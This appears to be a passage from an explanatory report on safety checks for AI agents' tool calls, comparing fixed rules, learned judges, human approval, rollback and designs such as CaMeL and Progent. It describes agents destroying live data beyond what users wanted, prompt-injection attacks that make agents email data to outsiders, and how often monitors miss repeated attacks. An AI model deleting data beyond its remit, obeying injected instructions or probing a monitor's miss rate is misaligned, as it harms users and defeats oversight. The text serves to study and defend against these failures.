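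A correct reading can go out of date before the action runs. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to the exact request, including the recipient and document version. Only a separate program can reach the outside service, and just before acting it compares the request with the approval and refuses if anything has changed.

A checker that is a language model can be safer when it reads less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a learned check that reads only the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the checker to a bad decision, and the tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Without this text, the checker cannot tell whether a job number came from a real query or the agent made it up. A fixed check can safely read the explanations and tool results, since their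 wording cannot change its rules.

### A request to delete a database

Suppose an agent tidying up after a test asks to delete a database called `orders-test`. The hosting service could apply a fixed check with four conditions.

| Test | What the check reads | It passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the service's own record for that database | the record says "test", whatever the name says |
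| Credential scope | the permissions of the agent's token | the token covers this project and covers deleting databases |
| Tested backup | the backup log | a trial restore of a copy less than 24 hours old succeeded, and the copy will survive the deletion |
| Approval | the approval record | a person approved the deletion of this database in the last ten minutes, and nobody has used that approval yet |

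If a test fails or a record is missing, the service refuses the request and reports which test caused the refusal. The check needs only a few lookups and no judgement. The PocketOS deletion would have passed the credential test, because the agent's token could delete volumes. It would have failed the environment test because the database was live, and the approval test because nobody had approved the deletion. Approval comes last so that the service interrupts a person only for requests that have passed the other three tests. The check has to run at the service, where the agent cannot bypass it.

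The same agent could destroy live data without asking to delete a database. Suppose a user asks it to cut storage costs and to hide customers' email addresses from the developers who use the test copy.

1. The agent changes the backup setting for the live database from "keep the last 30" to "keep the latest".
2. It replaces every email address with a placeholder, but it is connected to the live database instead of the test copy.
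3. It makes a fresh backup as a precaution, which overwrites the only good one.

Developers routinely make calls like these, and a check on deletions does not apply to any of them, yet the addresses are now gone. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports an experiment on this weakness, in which a checker with no memory of earlier calls approved all 500 requests in an abusive series because each was valid by itself.

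Some checkers therefore keep a history. Sankar and colleagues' rules can require that an earlier event has happened, or that a condition has held ever since. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a checker that blocks an outgoing call once the agent has read a restricted document. Recording commands may not be enough, however. *Tether* (2026) considers an agent that copies a file under a new name and uploads the copy. Rules about past commands would need a separate pattern for every possible chain of copies, so the checker has to record where each file's contents came from.

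### Finding dangerous sequences in advance

A rule about an agent's call history still catches only what its designers anticipated. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for aircraft and other hazardous systems, is a structured way to anticipate more. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to learned policies, lists five steps.

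1. Decide which losses to prevent and where the system's boundaries are.
2. Draw which parts command which others, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be dangerous.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise.
5. Write constraints that rule them out.

In the third step, analysts ask whether a command would be dangerous if someone gave it, left it out, gave it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. By asking about timing, an analyst can find that making a backup is dangerous just after the data has gone bad, if the new copy replaces the last good one. The resulting constraint is that nobody may overwrite the last copy of the live data that passed a trial restore. This stops the sequence above at the third call and would also stop sequences that nobody has listed.

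*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells the colleagues why. The analysis starts from what each person could lose, which is privacy for the user and timely notice of the change for the colleagues. It ends with two rules that software can enforce. Every email must leave out data that should be kept private from the recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. The software would block some sequences of calls, require others, allow others without asking, and refer the rest to the user.

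The evidence comes from a formal model, in which an analysis program searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. It found leaks only when the rules were absent, and the rules still allowed safe reschedulings. The software that would enforce the rules on a working agent had not yet been built, so there are no figures for completed tasks or cost. The rules also depend on labels. If the calendar tool does not mark the appointment as private, the email can reveal it without breaking any rule.

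### When stopping is not safe

Refusing a single tool call is even safer than braking a car, because nothing has happened yet. Stopping a job partway through many calls is harder to do safely. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old table to a new one, deleting each old record as it goes, and a check halts it after 40,000. The old version of the application is now missing 40,000 customers, and the new version is missing the other 60,000. Letting the agent finish might have been safer. Similarly, in San Francisco, a fallback that was reasonable in other circumstances did the harm.

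Anthropic's learned check stops the agent and asks a person after it refuses three tool calls in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Ending the process is sensible when an attacker has taken over the agent, but it could leave a migration half finished.

Within a single database, a transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and halting it restores the starting point. Work that spans several services usually needs the saga pattern, in which designers pair each step with another that offsets it, such as cancelling a booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts this pattern and warns that undoing one agent's work is hard when other agents are acting on the same systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an offsetting step can also fail.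 The check should therefore examine a long job before its first step and refuse to start it without a tested way to finish or reverse it. Thumm and Althoff's robot arm likewise begins a movement only with a verified way of stopping.

### Rehearsal, rollback and undo

Engineers can test a migration on a copy of the data first, which they cannot do with a collision between a car and a pedestrian. They can also save the old state, or delay a deletion as Railway now does. These advantages are large, but they cover fewer actions than one might expect.

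Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, they rated only 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These ratings are debatable, because when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals.

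Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, then someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A merge that compared all three versions kept the later edit, and it made no changes when the two edits overlapped. Deleting a table that the agent had created could also erase a row that someone had since added, leaving the database looking exactly as it had at the start.

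A snapshot can restore only the system that made it. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a payment, crashes, and restarts from a state saved before the payment. It pays again under a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. *AgentRewind* (2026) reduces the risk of repeating a mistake by restoring the agent's memory and environment together and keeping a record of the failed attempt, but it works only where the environment can be restored. Rollback of any kind is still rare in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in 27 of 435 works.

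### What to return after a refusal

ASTM's architecture for aircraft does not notify the planner of an override, but a checker on tool calls can notify an agent in a sentence. Sankar and colleagues compared two such messages using five language models on simulated customer service tasks. One message said only that the call had not run. The other named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. With the second message, agents recovered from 48 blocked actions instead of 34, and average task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, compared with 72.7 percent with no checker. Four models did better with the second message, but the largest fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. Each model tried each task once per version, so differences of a few points may be chance.

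Explaining a refusal to an agent can reveal too much or help the agent find a way around the rule. Ma and Schmid use fixed templates that contain no protected data and suggest a safe next step, such as saving a draft. In its refusals, Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

Software can also correct a tool call, much as a safety filter corrects a steering command. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent requests 70 more, Sankar and colleagues' software can propose 40 and prove that the rules allow it. It found a permitted correction for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. These corrections need more care than a safety filter's, because a robot that moves slightly slower than planned is still doing roughly the same thing, but paying 40 units of a 70-unit bill may be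 useless. Designers therefore have to specify which changes preserve the user's purpose.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each call can substitute for good rules only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93 percent. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Most of a car checker's interventions are false for the same reason: real hazards are rare.

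Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the learned check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap.

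People also switch the prompts off, as pilots would probably have done with a ground-collision system that pulled the aircraft up needlessly. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Waghmare and Sufi estimate that a cautious rule would have interrupted 1,209 harmless recorded runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People might tolerate that for a few tasks a day, but not for hundreds.

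Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Asking for approval once, before a long job, would also let users examine a migration before it starts.

Before auto mode's general release as the default, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

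### CaMeL, Progent and AgentSpec

Three designs put fixed checks around a language model in different ways. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values that the program needs.
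3. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every call against security rules.

A malicious email can change a value, but it cannot add a tool call to the program.

Progent lets the agent plan freely and checks each call against a list of permitted tools and settings. A language model drafts the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A conventional solver then determines whether each change gives the agent new permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, and the others need approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

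*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the software asks the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member.

Two later papers help compare the designs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) collects published results for CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tests CaMeL, Progent and its own design on AgentDojo and a similar set of tasks.

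| Design and test | Harmless tasks completed or allowed | Attacks or unsafe actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original test | 77%, against 84% without it | provably secure under its rules | not given |
| CaMeL, in *Agent-Sentry* | 31.0% | 99.3% blocked | 26.6 s per run |
| Progent, original test | 76.3%, against 79.4% without it | attack success cut from 39.9% to 1.0% | approval for 6% of rule changes |
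| Progent, in *Agent-Sentry* | 93.7% | 88.4% blocked | 4.3 s per run |
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | 54.3%, against 58.6% without it | hazardous tasks completed cut to zero | 1 to 3 ms per check |

CaMeL's two scores for harmless tasks differ widely, probably because many requests in the later test leave details for the agent to find in emails or web pages. A program written before the agent reads them cannot easily adapt to their contents. Differences between the models used may also have contributed.

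Progent's original result is impressive because the test assumed a user who approves every new permission. When a person reviewed the lists carefully, no attack succeeded. AgentSpec's result of zero is less surprising, since the researchers wrote its rules from descriptions of the risks it was tested on. In a separate test, its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79 percent) that a coding agent tried to run. The share rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the programs lacked the flaw the agent had been told to write. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

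How well a check works can depend on how agents pass data to each other. In a 2026 experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent summarised a database of job applicants and passed the summary to another agent as part of an instruction. An attacker's text in the summary made the second agent email the data to an outside address, even though every agent was running CaMeL. Sending untrusted data through a separate channel prevented this. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channel. The separate channel reduced the number of tasks completed, but by less with stronger models.

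Agents that work through a command line are harder to check, as the PocketOS deletion showed. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to that setting and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, while Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. The researchers made the adaptations themselves, so other adaptations might work better.

### Fixed rules or a learned judge

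Supporters of fixed rules point out that an attacker can keep trying. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to defeat auto mode, and after improvements the check still missed 7 percent of them. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten would succeed with probability

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

If a learned judge blocks each attempt with probability 0.93, handing over to a person after three refusals in a row lowers an attacker's chance of getting through to 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20% for one session, but the attacker may have other sessions to try. A fixed rule that blocks a request blocks it every time. Learned judges also depend heavily on their instructions. In *Agent-Sentry*, one model allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt, but only 82.0% and 75.5% with a plain one. Fixed rules also make proofs possible. Sankar and colleagues proved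 that their checker allows a call only if the written policy does. Unlike the proofs for robots, theirs needs no model of brakes or friction, but it does need accurate records, and it cannot show that the policy itself is right.

The opposing argument is that many instructions have no equivalent fixed rule. "Stay 10 cm from the wall" can be written as an inequality, but "do not delete anything important" depends on what the data means to someone. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to turn a vague instruction about spilling liquids into a rule, the model banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Its rule for protecting configuration files covered only the files named in its examples. *Agent-Sentry* describes a case in which some users ask the agent to email a contact called Lily, while in other runs a hidden instruction tells the agent to email her when the user only wanted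 to delete a calendar event. A fixed list of allowed addresses would either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails.

Rules strict enough to be safe can also keep an agent from doing much useful work. In one test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

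More precise rules can recover some of that work. Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. A rule that restricted the destination let the agent send a secret to the same service. A rule that searched the upload for complete lines from the secrets file missed a secret sent without the rest of its line. A rule that required the report's exact contents stopped both attacks in a small test but rejected two legitimate reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted those reports and still blocked the attacks. This approach works because status reports, unlike most emails, have a predictable form.

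The strongest designs combine fixed rules with learned models, but their results depend on how much they leave to the learned part. *Agent-Sentry* traces where each value in a call came from and sends only unclear cases to a language model. It allowed 96.4 percent of harmless runs, blocked 96.8 percent of attacks and referred 3.1 percent of decisions to the language model. A trained classifier made most of the other decisions. When hand-written rules replaced the classifier, the language model had to decide 31 percent of cases, and the share of harmless runs allowed fell to 89.3 percent. The trained version allowed only 64.4 percent of harmless runs on tasks unlike its training data. *Sapien* (2026) gives the learned part a narrower role, using fixed rules for the order of calls and a language model only for conditions that depend on meaning.

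A learned judge should not be able to override fixed rules on actions that nobody can undo, because even an occasional miss could do too much harm. Anthropic's "hard denies" do not quite achieve this, because they rely on a learned judge to recognise the categories of action it is designed never to approve. In the database example, a learned judge could refuse a deletion that the user never asked for, even if it passes all four tests, but it could not approve one that fails any of them.
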